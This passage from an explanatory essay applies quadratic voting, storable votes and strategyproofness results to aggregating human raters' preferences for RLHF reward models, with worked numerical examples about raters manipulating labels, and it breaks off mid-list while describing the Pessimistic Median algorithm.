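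They proved that pivotality differs between voters in equilibrium, so votes are not exactly proportional to utilities. But the expected inefficiency still falls to zero as N grows. (Their measure of inefficiency is 0 if the group always makes the better choice and ½ if it tosses a coin.)

If the average utility in the population is zero, votes are almost proportional to utilities, and each person's votes shrink as N^(−1/4), so each person buys half as many votes in a group 16 times as large. Suppose people cast β votes per unit of utility. Chance differences between voters then give the total a typical size of about β√N, so the probability that it lands close enough to zero for one vote to matter is proportional to 1/(β√N). Because v = p·u/2, β is proportional to that probability. So β² is proportional to 1/√N, and β to N^(−1/4).

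If the population favours the proposal on average, most people's votes in equilibrium shrink as 1/N, and the total settles near a fixed number. If that number were low, many opponents would find it worth buying enough votes to defeat the proposal alone, so the total couldn't stay there. If it were very high, nobody could profitably overturn the result, so votes would almost never matter and people would stop buying them. When the outcome switches sharply enough around a tie, the total settles where only the most extreme opponents would buy enough votes to reverse the result.

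Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. One appears with probability proportional to 1/N, and the group then usually makes the wrong choice. An ordinary voter's chance of affecting the outcome also comes mainly from the possibility of an extremist. Since extremists become rarer as the group grows, the expected welfare loss still approaches zero.

*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any number of options. Voters can buy votes for or against each option, and everyone's payment goes to the other voters in equal shares. An option with a vote total of V wins with a probability proportional to e^V. If the options differ in average utility, the chance of choosing the best one tends to 1 and each person's payment tends to zero as the group grows. Without votes against, a group can get stuck in an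 equilibrium that picks a worse option.

These theorems assume that voters' utilities are independent of one another and that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. They also apply to large groups, and Eguia and colleagues warn that small ones may choose inefficiently and that voters can collude. Simulations of small groups are more encouraging. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl cite numerical work by Bharat Chandar and Weyl in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percent of the achievable welfare, while majority voting could lose nearly all of it. Those simulations also covered only a single question, with votes bought with money.

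### Replacing the money with credits

Money lets wealthy voters buy more influence. Suppose a one-point change is worth $5 to each majority rater and $1 to each minority rater, because the majority is richer. In dollars, the majority loses 15 from medical caution and the two minority raters gain 12, so caution fails, although it would add 9 points of welfare. Equal credits remove this advantage, as Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, point out. Each voter i receives B credits and may cast any votes that satisfy

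Σ (votes of voter i on question k)² ≤ B,

where the sum runs over all the questions. Georgescu and colleagues formalise a version in which voters divide credits among the options in one election. The running example is closer to a 2017 proposal by Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos, in which voters spread credits over several yes-or-no referendums.

Since unspent credits have no value, a voter with utilities u_k has no reason to save any and chooses votes v_k to

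maximise Σ p_k·u_k·v_k, subject to Σ v_k² ≤ B,

where p_k is the chance that one more vote decides question k. Write λ for the value to the voter of one more credit. At the best allocation, the last fraction of a vote on each question must be worth what it costs, so

p_k·u_k = 2λ·v_k for every k.

Votes are thus proportional to p_k·u_k. Since the voter spends the whole budget, the squares of the votes add up to B, which gives

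v_k = √B · p_k·u_k / √(Σ_j (p_j·u_j)²).

The denominator is the length of the voter's list of pivotality-weighted utilities, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Casella and Sanchez show in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that when pivotality is the same on every question, the votes are the voter's utilities divided by their length and multiplied by √B. Every ballot that uses the full budget lies on a sphere of radius √B, and the voter picks the point in the direction of their utilities.

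If a voter doubles every p_k, the ballot stays the same, so voters with credits only need to agree on how close the questions are relative to each other. A question that everyone expects to be close will still attract extra votes. With money, a voter who overestimates the power of a vote buys too many votes.

Hylland and Zeckhauser studied decisions about quantities, where pivotality does not matter. In their scheme, as Tideman and Plassmann describe it, the government proposes a level for each of several public goods, and each citizen requests increases or decreases whose squares cannot sum to more than the citizen's points. The government adds all the requests to its proposal and repeats the process until the requests cancel out. Each request shifts the level by its own size, so nobody has to guess whether a vote will be decisive.

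### The running example with 100 credits

In this example, all five raters have 100 credits and consider the three questions equally close. The majority raters' utilities for caution, length and tone are −1, +2 and +2, a vector of magnitude √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The minority raters' utilities are +6, −2 and +3, a vector of magnitude √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7. Each rater's votes are their utilities divided by the magnitude of their vector and multiplied by √100 = 10.

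| Votes cast | Medical caution | Answer length | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each majority rater | −3.3 | +6.7 | +6.7 |
| Each minority rater | +8.6 | −2.9 | +4.3 |
| Total with two minority raters | +7.1 | +14.3 | +28.6 |
| Total with one minority rater | −1.4 | +17.1 | +24.3 |

With two minority raters, medical caution wins by 7.1 votes even though raters oppose it 3 to 2, because each minority rater spends about 73 credits on it and each majority rater spends only 11. All three outcomes match the sums of utilities.

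The size of the budget matters only if votes must be whole numbers. With one credit, a rater could then cast only one vote on one question. Georgescu and colleagues note that this amounts to one person, one vote, with a choice of which election to vote in.

### What the budget leaves out

With one minority rater, caution loses by 1.4 votes, although it would raise total welfare by 3 points. The lone rater could not win by caring more, because nobody can cast more than 10 votes on a question and the three majority raters together cast 10 against caution. Even a rater who gained 600 points would fall just short, because keeping any credits for the other two questions leaves fewer than 10 votes for caution.

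A rater's ballot does not depend on the overall scale of their utilities. Suppose the lone minority rater's utilities were ten times as large on all three questions, at +60, −20 and +30. The ballot would be the same, and caution would still lose by 1.4 votes, even though it would raise total welfare by 57 points. Shorter answers would still win by 17.1 votes, although they would now reduce total welfare by 14 points.

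The error can also favour the minority. If the two minority raters' utilities were a tenth of their original size, caution would lower total welfare by 1.8 points but still win by 7.1 votes. A plain head count would give the better result.

The votes would track total welfare if everyone's utilities had the same length. Casella and Sanchez suggest that this may be approximately true when there are many questions, since large and small stakes could even out for each person. For example, if we add a fourth question on which each majority rater has a stake of 6.3 points and the minority rater has none, everyone's utilities have a length of about 7, and caution passes by 4.3 votes even with one minority rater. Nobody's opinion of caution has changed, but the majority raters now spend some of their credits on the fourth question. A longer list of questions wouldn't help a rater who has more at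 stake than the others on most of them, as someone with a chronic illness might.

The theorems for money therefore don't automatically apply to the scheme with credits. Georgescu and colleagues argue that the large-group results carry over to a fixed budget because payments shrink towards zero as the population grows, so even a tiny budget is enough. That argument doesn't account for what voters do with the rest of the budget. Someone with little at stake buys few votes with money, because they keep what they don't spend, but uses all their credits, because leftover credits are worthless.

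Another way to close the gap is to define welfare in terms of credits. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl do this for voters who have a stock of credits to use over a long series of decisions, assuming that society considers the distribution of credits fair. The outcome is then optimal by that measure. As Tideman and Plassmann note about Hylland and Zeckhauser's points, a result that is efficient in points matches one that is efficient in dollars only if a point is worth the same amount of money to everyone.

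The equilibrium theory is also incomplete. Casella and Sanchez say nobody had worked out the equilibria of quadratic voting over several elections at once, and they assume voters treat each vote as equally likely to matter. Georgescu and colleagues later showed that a computer can quickly check whether a given set of ballots is an equilibrium, but that doesn't establish whether the outcome is good.

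### Linear tokens and storable votes

Under a simpler scheme where every vote costs one token, a rater who takes pivotality as given would put every token on the question with the largest p_k·|u_k|, because a vote on any other question would cost the same and achieve less. Tideman and Plassmann say that ordinary point voting almost always encourages this concentration. Quadratic prices give raters a reason to spread their tokens across questions, because the first fraction of a vote on any question costs almost nothing.

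With 100 linear tokens, each minority rater casts 100 votes for medical caution. The majority raters cast none against it, because they care more about length and tone. Caution therefore wins with either one or two minority raters, which happens to be right in both cases. But if each majority rater lost 1.9 points from caution and a lone minority rater gained 5, total welfare would fall by 0.7, and caution would still win by 100 votes to none. Linear tokens show only each rater's top priority. The outcome for answer length would also be arbitrary, since the majority raters care equally about length and tone and could put all their tokens on either.

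Alessandra Casella's storable votes scheme, proposed in 2005, gives each voter a regular vote on every question and a few bonus votes to use on any of them. Casella and Sanchez summarise results showing that, in a large electorate with independent preferences, voters do best to put all their bonus votes on one question. The organiser can therefore simplify the scheme to one regular vote per question and a single bonus vote.

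They also give a formula for the benefit. Suppose there are K questions, a bonus vote counts as much as θ regular votes, and both sides of every question have equally strong feelings on average. Let m be a person's average strength of preference and M the expected strength on the question they care about most. Compared with deciding at random, storable votes then increase expected welfare by

(K·m + θ·M) / (m·(K + θ))

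times as much as majority voting does. This ratio is always above 1, since M is larger than m. For three questions, strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bonus vote worth one regular vote, m is 0.5 and M is 0.75, so the ratio is 2.25/2, or 1.125. The improvement over random decisions is 12.5 percent larger than under majority voting. The formula describes an average over many possible electorates, so storable votes can still make a particular result worse.

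In the running example, the bonus votes of two minority raters turn a 3–2 defeat for caution into a 4–3 win. If there is just one minority rater, the bonus vote only narrows the defeat from 3–1 to 3–2. The table gives the margin for caution under each scheme, assuming that all questions seem equally close.

| Scheme | Two minority raters | One minority rater |
|---|---|---|
| Head count | −1 | −2 |
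| Quadratic votes bought with money | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Quadratic votes, 100 credits each | +7.1 | −1.4 |
| Linear votes, 100 tokens each | +200 | +100 |
| One regular vote per question and one bonus vote | +1 | −1 |
| Sum of utilities, in points | +9 | +3 |

Storable votes and quadratic credits lead to the same decisions here, and storable votes are easier to explain. But quadratic credits record more about a rater's preferences, because second and third priorities affect the vote totals in proportion to their strength. With storable votes, a single bonus vote counts the same whether the top priority is far ahead of the others or barely ahead.

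### Is equal influence fair?

In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl argue that one person, one vote is fair because it gives everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome, but that it doesn't weight interests in proportion to their strength. A fixed budget preserves equality between people and lets each person decide where to use their influence. *Quadratic Voting*, an introduction by RadicalxChange, which promotes the method, describes this as equal power to direct the group's attention.

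Every rater gets the same number of credits, but the total number of votes they can cast depends on how they spread those credits. A rater with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one question or about 5.8 on each of three, for a total of 17.3. People who concentrate on one issue therefore get fewer votes overall, but they can outvote a less interested majority on that issue.

Ratings can't distinguish high stakes from a habit of using large numbers, so there is a good case for ignoring scale, as a budget does. Doing so is also close to relative utilitarianism, an established view of welfare that Casella and Sanchez mention as the only approach to satisfy a particular set of axioms. Under this view, each person's total utility is rescaled to run from 0 for their worst possible outcome to 1 for their best before the developer adds it up. This means dividing by 5 for a majority rater and by 11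 for a minority rater, whereas the quadratic budget divides by 3 and 7. Both methods approve medical caution with two minority raters and reject it with one.

But the budget also gives full influence to people who hardly care. Suppose the three majority raters were replaced by three who lose 0.01 points from caution and gain 0.02 from each of the other changes. If votes cost money, these raters would buy almost none. With the fixed budget, they would cast the same ballots as the original majority and defeat the lone minority rater, who would miss out on 6 points so that the others could avoid a combined loss of 0.03.

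Someone who believes that each person's interests should count equally, point for point, should regard this as a welfare loss, while someone who believes in giving each person an equal say can accept the loss for the sake of a fair procedure. If the only evidence of high stakes is that some raters say so, equal budgets are a sensible default for a developer. If independent evidence shows that a group has more at stake across the whole list, as patients might on a list of medical questions, the developer could give its members more credits, but would have to justify doing so to everyone else.

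## Turning budgeted votes into a reward model

Raters vote on a short list of questions, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody voted on. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) treats this as a basic difference between voting theory and RLHF. Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of options and voters who have considered them all, whereas RLHF raters compare small samples from an unlimited range of responses. A developer with budgeted votes therefore needs a formula that turns the votes into training targets, and enough examples for the model to generalise.

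No published project appears to have trained a language model on votes that people bought with a limited budget. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, found that major AI companies had explored democratic approaches to alignment but had not meaningfully adopted them. *VickreyFeedback* (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on preference data from a simulated auction. A developer could still use published methods to turn budgeted votes into a reward model, by fitting reward gaps to the votes, weighting ordinary comparisons by votes, or estimating a separate reward for each rater and limiting each rater's influence.

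### Fitting reward gaps to votes

A developer can reuse Whitfill and Slocum's squared-error loss with votes in place of dollars, counting votes for the other response as negative. The reward gap that minimizes this loss is the average number of votes per rater. In the running example with 100 credits each, the two minority raters cast a total of 17.1 votes for medical caution and the three majority raters cast a total of 10 against it. The average across the five raters is 1.43, so the cautious answer gets the higher reward. If one minority rater is removed, the average falls to −0.36 and the cautious answer gets the lower reward.

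The data must include raters who saw a question and spent nothing on it. If 1,000 people see a question and only one votes, casting 3 votes, the average is 0.003, or 3 if the developer leaves out the zeros. The votes also need rescaling before training. Giving everyone 400 credits instead of 100 doubles every vote and every reward gap, which has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled their dollar amounts to have the same standard deviation as the rewards from a Bradley–Terry model.

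Trade-offs between prompts are a harder problem. The average votes are 1.43 for caution, 2.86 for shorter answers and 5.71 for a warmer tone. A model trained on them would assign shorter answers twice as much reward as medical caution, although caution adds 9 points of total welfare and shorter answers add only 2. The budget causes this by shrinking the minority's utilities more than the majority's. All three changes win the vote, but a model that has to give up some of one to get more of another would make the wrong trade.

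### Weighting comparisons by votes

Most of the alignment methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only pairwise labels as input. A developer who wants to stay close to that format can keep the Bradley–Terry loss and multiply each term by the number of votes. If raters cast A votes for y′ and B votes for y, and d is the reward gap, the loss for that pair is

Loss = −A·log σ(d) − B·log σ(−d).

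Its slope is (A + B)·σ(d) − A. The loss is smallest where the slope is zero, which means σ(d) = A / (A + B), or

d = log(A / B).

For medical caution, the weighted gap is log(17.1 / 10) = 0.54. If all labels had equal weight, the gap would be log(2 / 3) = −0.41, so the weights reverse its sign. With one minority rater, the weighted gap is −0.15.

| Change, with two minority raters | Gap from equal labels | Gap from average votes | Gap from weighted comparisons | Weighted, plus one vote on each side | Sum of utilities |
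|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical caution | −0.41 | +1.43 | +0.54 | +0.50 | +9 |
| Answer length | +0.41 | +2.86 | +1.25 | +1.14 | +2 |
| Tone | no limit | +5.71 | no limit | +3.39 | +12 |

Nobody votes against a warmer tone, so the weighted loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, offer a remedy. They replace the vote share A / (A + B) with

(A + c) / (A + B + 2c),

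where c is a small positive number. Setting c to 1 has the same effect as adding one vote to each side. Their formula also distinguishes between a 15–14 result and a 101–9 result, giving targets of 52 and 91 percent, while ordinary training uses 100 percent for both.

Cho and colleagues trained language models this way on vote totals from Reddit. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the result to the same model before preference training. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, vote-based DPO won 51.8 percent of these comparisons on the training subject, against 42.1 percent for ordinary DPO. Much of the improvement may come from softening the labels rather than from using vote counts, because a method that ignored the counts and assumed a 30 percent error rate for every label reached 48.4 percent. For a smaller Pythia model, the vote-based version's lead was within the margin of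 error. Reddit users can vote on as many comments as they like, so the totals show how many people liked a comment but not what they would have given up for it.

The formula for c treats votes as independent evidence, but bought votes aren't independent, since a minority rater's 8.6 votes all come from one person. The formula also makes the gaps between rewards depend on the size of the budget. If each rater had one credit instead of 100, every vote total would be a tenth as large, and with c still at 1, the gap for caution would fall from 0.50 to 0.31. A developer who changes the budget should therefore change c in proportion to the votes.

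*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar loss, with weights taken from annotators' strength grades. The weighted version scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 91.5 percent for the ordinary loss. The paper likens weighting to showing the model the stronger comparisons more than once. But the team gave each pair a single label, the average of its three most similar annotations, and discarded pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero. If the five raters in the running example graded caution as −1, −1, −1, +3 and +3, this procedure would keep the three −1s and remove the minority as outliers. A loss for budgeted votes would need to keep both sides of a contested question.

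*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) instead weights each rater's labels according to the chance that a lottery for a demographically balanced panel would pick that rater. Across Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this consistently beat equal weighting, though training only on a selected panel's labels did even better. The experiment is good evidence that weights in a preference loss can change a model's behaviour. However, the organisers set the weights, so raters could not shift influence from one question to another.

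Weighted comparisons preserve less information about the strength of raters' preferences than average votes do. A result of 2 votes to 1 gives the same best-fitting reward gap as 200 to 100. The larger totals matter only when the reward model cannot fit every pair, because it then fits the heavily weighted pairs more closely. Average votes are therefore better when raters' trade-offs between questions matter, and weighted comparisons are better when the developer mainly wants to identify the right winner and use a standard training method.

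### A separate reward for each rater

The developer could also impose the budget in software. Liu and colleagues describe recent reward models that give individual annotators or groups their own rewards. One combines information about the annotator with features of the response through a low-rank matrix, so a few shared patterns account for the differences between people. The developer can substitute each rater's estimated reward gaps for utilities in the quadratic-voting formula and calculate the ballot that rater would have cast. If the estimates are accurate and the questions seem equally close, these are the votes raters would have bought, but nobody has to learn how quadratic prices work. The calculation also removes a source of error in plain comparisons, because a rater's consistency multiplies all of that rater's estimated gaps by the same amount and therefore cancels out.

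The estimates still have to show which questions matter more to each rater. Plain labels cannot show this for a rater who always picks the answer they prefer, because the estimated gaps are all equal and the calculated ballot puts 5.8 votes on each of three questions. If all five raters were that consistent, medical caution would lose by 5.8 votes, just as it would lose a head count. To avoid this, raters would have to supply grades or amounts, or spend actual credits. Predictions about individuals are also imprecise. Raj cites a 2026 benchmark of individual users' preferences on which the best frontier reward models scored 75.9 percent.

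### Limiting how far one rater can move the result

Instead of normalising each rater's rewards, a developer can combine them with a rule that limits everyone's effect. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, designed such rules for cases where people score only a few of many options. Their quadratically regularised median of the scores θ₁, θ₂, … is the number z that minimises

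z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ_n|.

Without the first term, z would be the ordinary median. The first term pulls z towards zero, more strongly when L is small. Each score pulls z towards itself with a force of 1, however far away it is, so away from ties the minimum lies where

z = L · (number of scores above z − number below z).

Removing one rater changes the total pull by at most 1, so the result moves by at most L. Averages and ordinary medians lack this guarantee. One person can move an average any distance with an extreme score, and if nobody else has scored a response, the median is whatever score that person submits. With L = 0.5, a single rater can move an unscored response at most 0.5 from zero.

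Medical caution shows that limiting each rater's influence does not by itself make the result reflect how strongly raters feel. The raters' utilities are −1, −1, −1, +6 and +6. At z = −0.5, two scores lie above and three below, so the formula gives 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −0.5. Caution loses, and it would lose by the same amount if the minority raters gained 600 points each. The budgeted votes of −3.3 and +8.6 also give −0.5, because only the number of raters on each side matters here. Quadratic voting also limits a rater's votes on any one question, but it lets raters choose the questions on which they come close to the limit.

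Allouah and colleagues offer another rule that suits budgeted votes better. It limits scores to a range around a regularised median, then averages them. The range widens as more people take part. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, the result is the plain average once at least 8Δ / L people have scored the option. Votes bought with 100 credits lie between −10 and 10, so with L = 0.5 this takes 160 raters. If 96 of them had the majority's preferences and 64 the minority's, caution would get the full average of 1.43. When few people answer, the rule protects against extreme votes but also suppresses strong preferences. With five raters, it cuts the minority's votes down to 0.5 each and returns −0.25.

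### Small budgets and different batches

Reward-model training uses thousands of prompts. A rater who divided 100 credits equally among 1,000 prompts could cast about 0.32 votes on each. If votes had to be whole numbers, the rater could vote on at most 100 prompts. Few people could also compare the importance of 1,000 prompts. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead divided the work among more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five judging each of 40,476 samples. That averages roughly 20 to 30 judgements per person.

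When the work is split, raters see different batches, and what a vote means depends on the other questions in the batch. Suppose the majority raters' batches paired medical caution with questions they didn't care about. Each would spend all 100 credits against caution, casting 10 votes instead of 3.3. If the minority raters still had the original three questions, caution would lose by 12.9 votes instead of winning by 7.1, although nobody's preferences had changed.

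In a related result, Allouah and colleagues proved that when people score different options on their own scales, no reasonable rule that rescales each person's scores separately can always recover their preferences, even if everyone agrees. A fixed budget rescales each person's scores separately in this way. Allouah and colleagues solve the problem by comparing people on options they have both scored.

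For example, suppose four responses have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters score the first three as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. The middle two responses, which both groups scored, differ by 2 points on the first group's scale and 4 on the second's. Halving the second group's scores gives 0, 2 and 3, and subtracting 2 then makes them match the first group's on the shared responses. The combined scores are −3, −2, 0 and 1, which are the true scores minus 1. The full method, Mehestan, first rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, then estimates the scaling and shift from many pairs of people, and finally takes a regularised median for each option, limiting each person's effect at every step.

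The method needs a lot of raters. Its guarantee of recovering unanimous preferences applies when more than

(8 / L) · (largest true gap / smallest true gap)²

people have scored each option. In the example, with L = 0.5, that is 16 × 16 = 256 people per response, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* had three to five. The guarantee may be stricter than necessary. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, Mehestan recovered the true scores well once people had scored enough options, though a simpler method did better when they had scored very few. All the honest voters in those simulations shared the same underlying preferences, so the results say little about raters whose interests conflict.

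Shared questions would allow a similar correction for budgeted votes. If every batch included the question about tone, the developer could express each rater's other votes relative to their vote on tone. That would remove the effect of the batch, but it would also remove the limit on influence. Someone who hardly cared about tone would get very large relative votes on everything else. Large random batches are safer because differences in the importance of their questions tend to average out. If the batches differ in size, the number of credits should be proportional to the number of questions. Otherwise, a rater with four times as many equally important questions would cast half as many votes on each.

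### Voting on principles

People could instead spend credits on a short list of principles and leave the individual prompts to an AI model. Constitutional AI already works this way once the list is complete. A model compares responses using written principles, and its judgements replace many human labels. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that, in Collective Constitutional AI, researchers gathered suggestions from about 1,000 people and reduced them to 75 principles. The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the process with Anthropic, writes in *Community Models* that they used the principles to fine-tune a Claude model. It performed as well on benchmarks as a model trained on Anthropic's own list, and showed less bias.

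Votes on principles can therefore influence a trained model. But participants had no budget, and the principles that most of them supported won. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises the process for offering no formal guarantees and suggests treating it as a multi-winner election, in which voters choose a set of principles.

A budget could also supply weights. Let V_k be the vote total for principle k, and let an AI judge give a score s_k between −1 and 1 for how much better response y′ follows that principle than response y. The target for the reward gap could then be

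Σ V_k · s_k.

The principles will sometimes conflict. If adding warnings to a medical answer makes it longer, the response gains 7.1 for caution and loses 14.3 for length. The model therefore learns to leave the warnings out, even though caution won its vote and the raters' utilities favour the warnings by 9 − 2 = 7 points. Asking about the conflict directly would not help here. If the ballot asked whether to add warnings even if they make answers longer, with tone as the only other question, the warnings would lose by 6.2 votes. The equal budgets again cause the error, so describing the principles better would not correct it.

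### Credits that carry over

Developers retrain their models repeatedly, so they could let raters save credits for later rounds. The blogger nishio points out, in notes on Lalley and Weyl's 2018 paper, that the voice credits in their proposal keep their value for future votes. Raters with little at stake in the current round would then have a reason not to spend all their credits.

Letting raters carry credits between rounds could also help a lone minority rater. Suppose each person has 200 credits for two rounds. The first round has the usual three questions, and the second has a single new question, on which each majority rater has a stake of 4 points and the minority rater has none. In the first round, the majority raters save most of their credits and cast 2.8 votes each against caution, while the minority rater spends everything and casts 12.1 votes for it. Caution wins by 3.6 votes,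 but it loses by 1.4 if everyone instead has 100 credits that expire after the round.

This only works if raters can predict the questions in later rounds and expect to take part in them. The developer would need to keep the same raters and track their balances for months. That is hard with a changing crowd of contractors who each do a few dozen tasks, so a stable panel would be more suitable.

### Language models that vote with a budget

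The nearest working system uses language models as voters. In *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), three models answer the same problem, and each then divides up to 100 credits between the other two models' answers. The software blocks votes for a model's own answer, scales down any overspending, and takes the square root of each answer's share of the budget. A 64–36 split therefore gives 0.8 and 0.6 votes, and an even split gives about 0.71 each. The models then see the scores and criticisms and try again, usually for two or three more rounds.

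| Test | Models | Average member | Best member | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Three small models | 53.9% | 74.2% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Three larger models | 73.3% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5, hard problems | Three small models | 40.8% | 52.9% | 71.2% |

Most of this improvement cannot come from the quadratic budget, because the models also read one another's work and revise their answers. Pecerskis and Smirnovs tested the voting rule separately on AIME 2025 with the small models. In the best round, accuracy was 82.5 percent with the quadratic budget and 78.3 percent without it. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to little more than one problem. The test also does not separate the effect of the budget from that of the square root.

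Each budget covers one round on one problem, so a model cannot save credits for a problem it handles better. The problems have correct answers, and the votes are evidence about which answer is right. Unlike a patient who relies on medical warnings, a model loses nothing if the group picks the wrong answer. Pecerskis and Smirnovs use the votes only to choose answers and leave training on the votes to future work.

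## Misreporting when labels cost the rater nothing

A rater who will use the finished model, or who cares about the answers other people get from it, can sometimes gain by giving a false label. Ordinary RLHF doesn't discourage this, because it doesn't penalize false labels. Comparisons leave less room for exaggeration than stated amounts, but they don't rule it out.

Strategic raters misreport to get a model that suits them, and they label honestly whenever honesty serves that aim. Careless raters want to finish the task and get paid, and they make mistakes in no particular direction. Malicious raters want a harmful model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise separates inattentive labelers from strategic and ideologically motivated ones. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Check questions can catch careless raters. A strategyproof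 scheme, in which nobody can gain by reporting false preferences, removes a strategic rater's reason to lie, but it would only lead a malicious rater to report a harmful preference accurately.

### How a false label pays

If a developer follows the majority label on a single pair of answers, a rater gains nothing by lying, because a vote for the answer they like less can only help that answer. With three or more answers, lying can get a rater a result they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count implicit in RLHF can give annotators a reason to misreport. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, C beats B by one point. If two of the nine voters who rank B first, C second and A last falsely rank A above C, C loses two points and B wins. Even one such voter can force a tie. In RLHF, these voters would be raters who label response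 A as better than response C, although they think the opposite.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that estimate a separate reward for each rater and then combine the estimates. In its model, every response has known features, and a rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. A strategic rater picks a false set of weights and labels every comparison as a person with those weights would.

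Their example has two raters, two responses, and two features, accuracy and warmth. Response A has 0.5 of each feature, and response B has 0.75 of accuracy and no warmth. Rater 1 cares only about accuracy and rater 2 only about warmth. A's total value is 1 and B's is 0.75, so a method that maximizes total welfare picks A, and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth by reporting a weight of −1 on it, A's reported total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the method picks B. Rater 1 then gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing.

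The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off rater. Suppose rater 2 now weights accuracy and warmth at 0.5 each. A is worth 0.5 to both raters, while B is worth 0.75 to rater 1 and 0.375 to rater 2, so the method picks A. If rater 1 claims to dislike warmth, A appears worth nothing to rater 1, so the method picks B again.

### Overstating a feature that nobody values

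In the first example, the lie reduces total welfare by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues also constructed a case in which one rater's lie eliminates nearly all of it. The table shows their construction for five raters, with emoji as a feature no rater cares about. Each rater's weights can have a length of at most 4.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of response A | 9.90 | 0 | 0 |
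| Features of response B | 0 | 1 | 9.95 |
| Weights of each of four raters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth rater's true weights | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth rater's false weights | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With honest labels, A is worth 4 × 9.90 = 39.6 in total and B is worth 1, so the method picks A and the fifth rater gets nothing. With the false weights, B appears to be worth 4 × 9.95 = 39.8, so B narrowly wins. The fifth rater gains 1 point, and total welfare drops from 39.6 to 1. If B had only 0.1 of warmth, and the other numbers changed slightly to match, welfare would drop from almost 40 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that with enough data, a single strategic rater can make this kind of method almost arbitrarily bad.

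The fifth rater only has to be consistent to fake a strong liking for emoji. When two responses differ only in how many emoji they contain, this rater nearly always picks the one with more, while a person who doesn't care about emoji would choose at random.

The lie succeeds because the honest raters use only a quarter of the permitted range. If their weight on accuracy were 4, response A would be worth 158 and the fifth rater could not change the outcome. The lie would also fail if everyone's weight vectors had to have the same length, as under a fixed quadratic budget, because the honest raters would outweigh the fifth by about four to one. But budgets create other opportunities for manipulation.

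### What a strategyproof method gives up

An RLHF method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any such method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For five raters, that is 20 percent. More data wouldn't raise this limit, since it holds even when the method has complete information about what each rater reports.

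The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1973 and 1975. Under the theorem, a voting rule that involves no chance and can select at least three options is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their first choice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a training problem. Each option becomes a response, and each voter becomes a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one rater, the dictator, or never choose more than two of the responses. Either way, it can do very badly. Suppose the dictator's first choice is worth almost nothing to the other four raters, who all rank the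 dictator's second choice first. The method picks a response worth about 1 in total, although another is worth almost 5. A method that only ever picks from two responses loses nearly all the possible value when all the raters dislike both.

Randomizing the rule doesn't help in the worst case. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two options. Suppose five raters each have a different favourite but all share a second choice, which each values at 0.99. Picking a dictator at random gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice gives 4.95.

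These examples are extreme, and a strategyproof method can do much better on ordinary questions. In the running example, adopting all three changes gives the best total, 9 + 2 + 12 = 23 points. A majority rater acting as dictator would reject medical caution, which lowers the total to 14, and a minority rater would reject shorter answers, which lowers it to 21. Choosing the dictator at random from the five raters gives an expected 16.8 points, or 73 percent of the best total.

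*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that random dictatorship is strategyproof when utilities are weighted sums of features. It also shows that ordinary RLHF on pooled labels becomes a random dictatorship in the limiting case where choices contain no noise and each rater has the same weight on every question. Voting separately on each question is also strategyproof, and in the running example it gives the same result as a dictator from the majority. Both schemes prevent exaggeration by ignoring how much a rater cares. Nobody has fully described the other strategyproof schemes, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a short list of options.

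### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie in return for better welfare. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons, by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the rater reported.
3. Take one point from each rater's region and compute the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice of points, which gives a set of possible medians.
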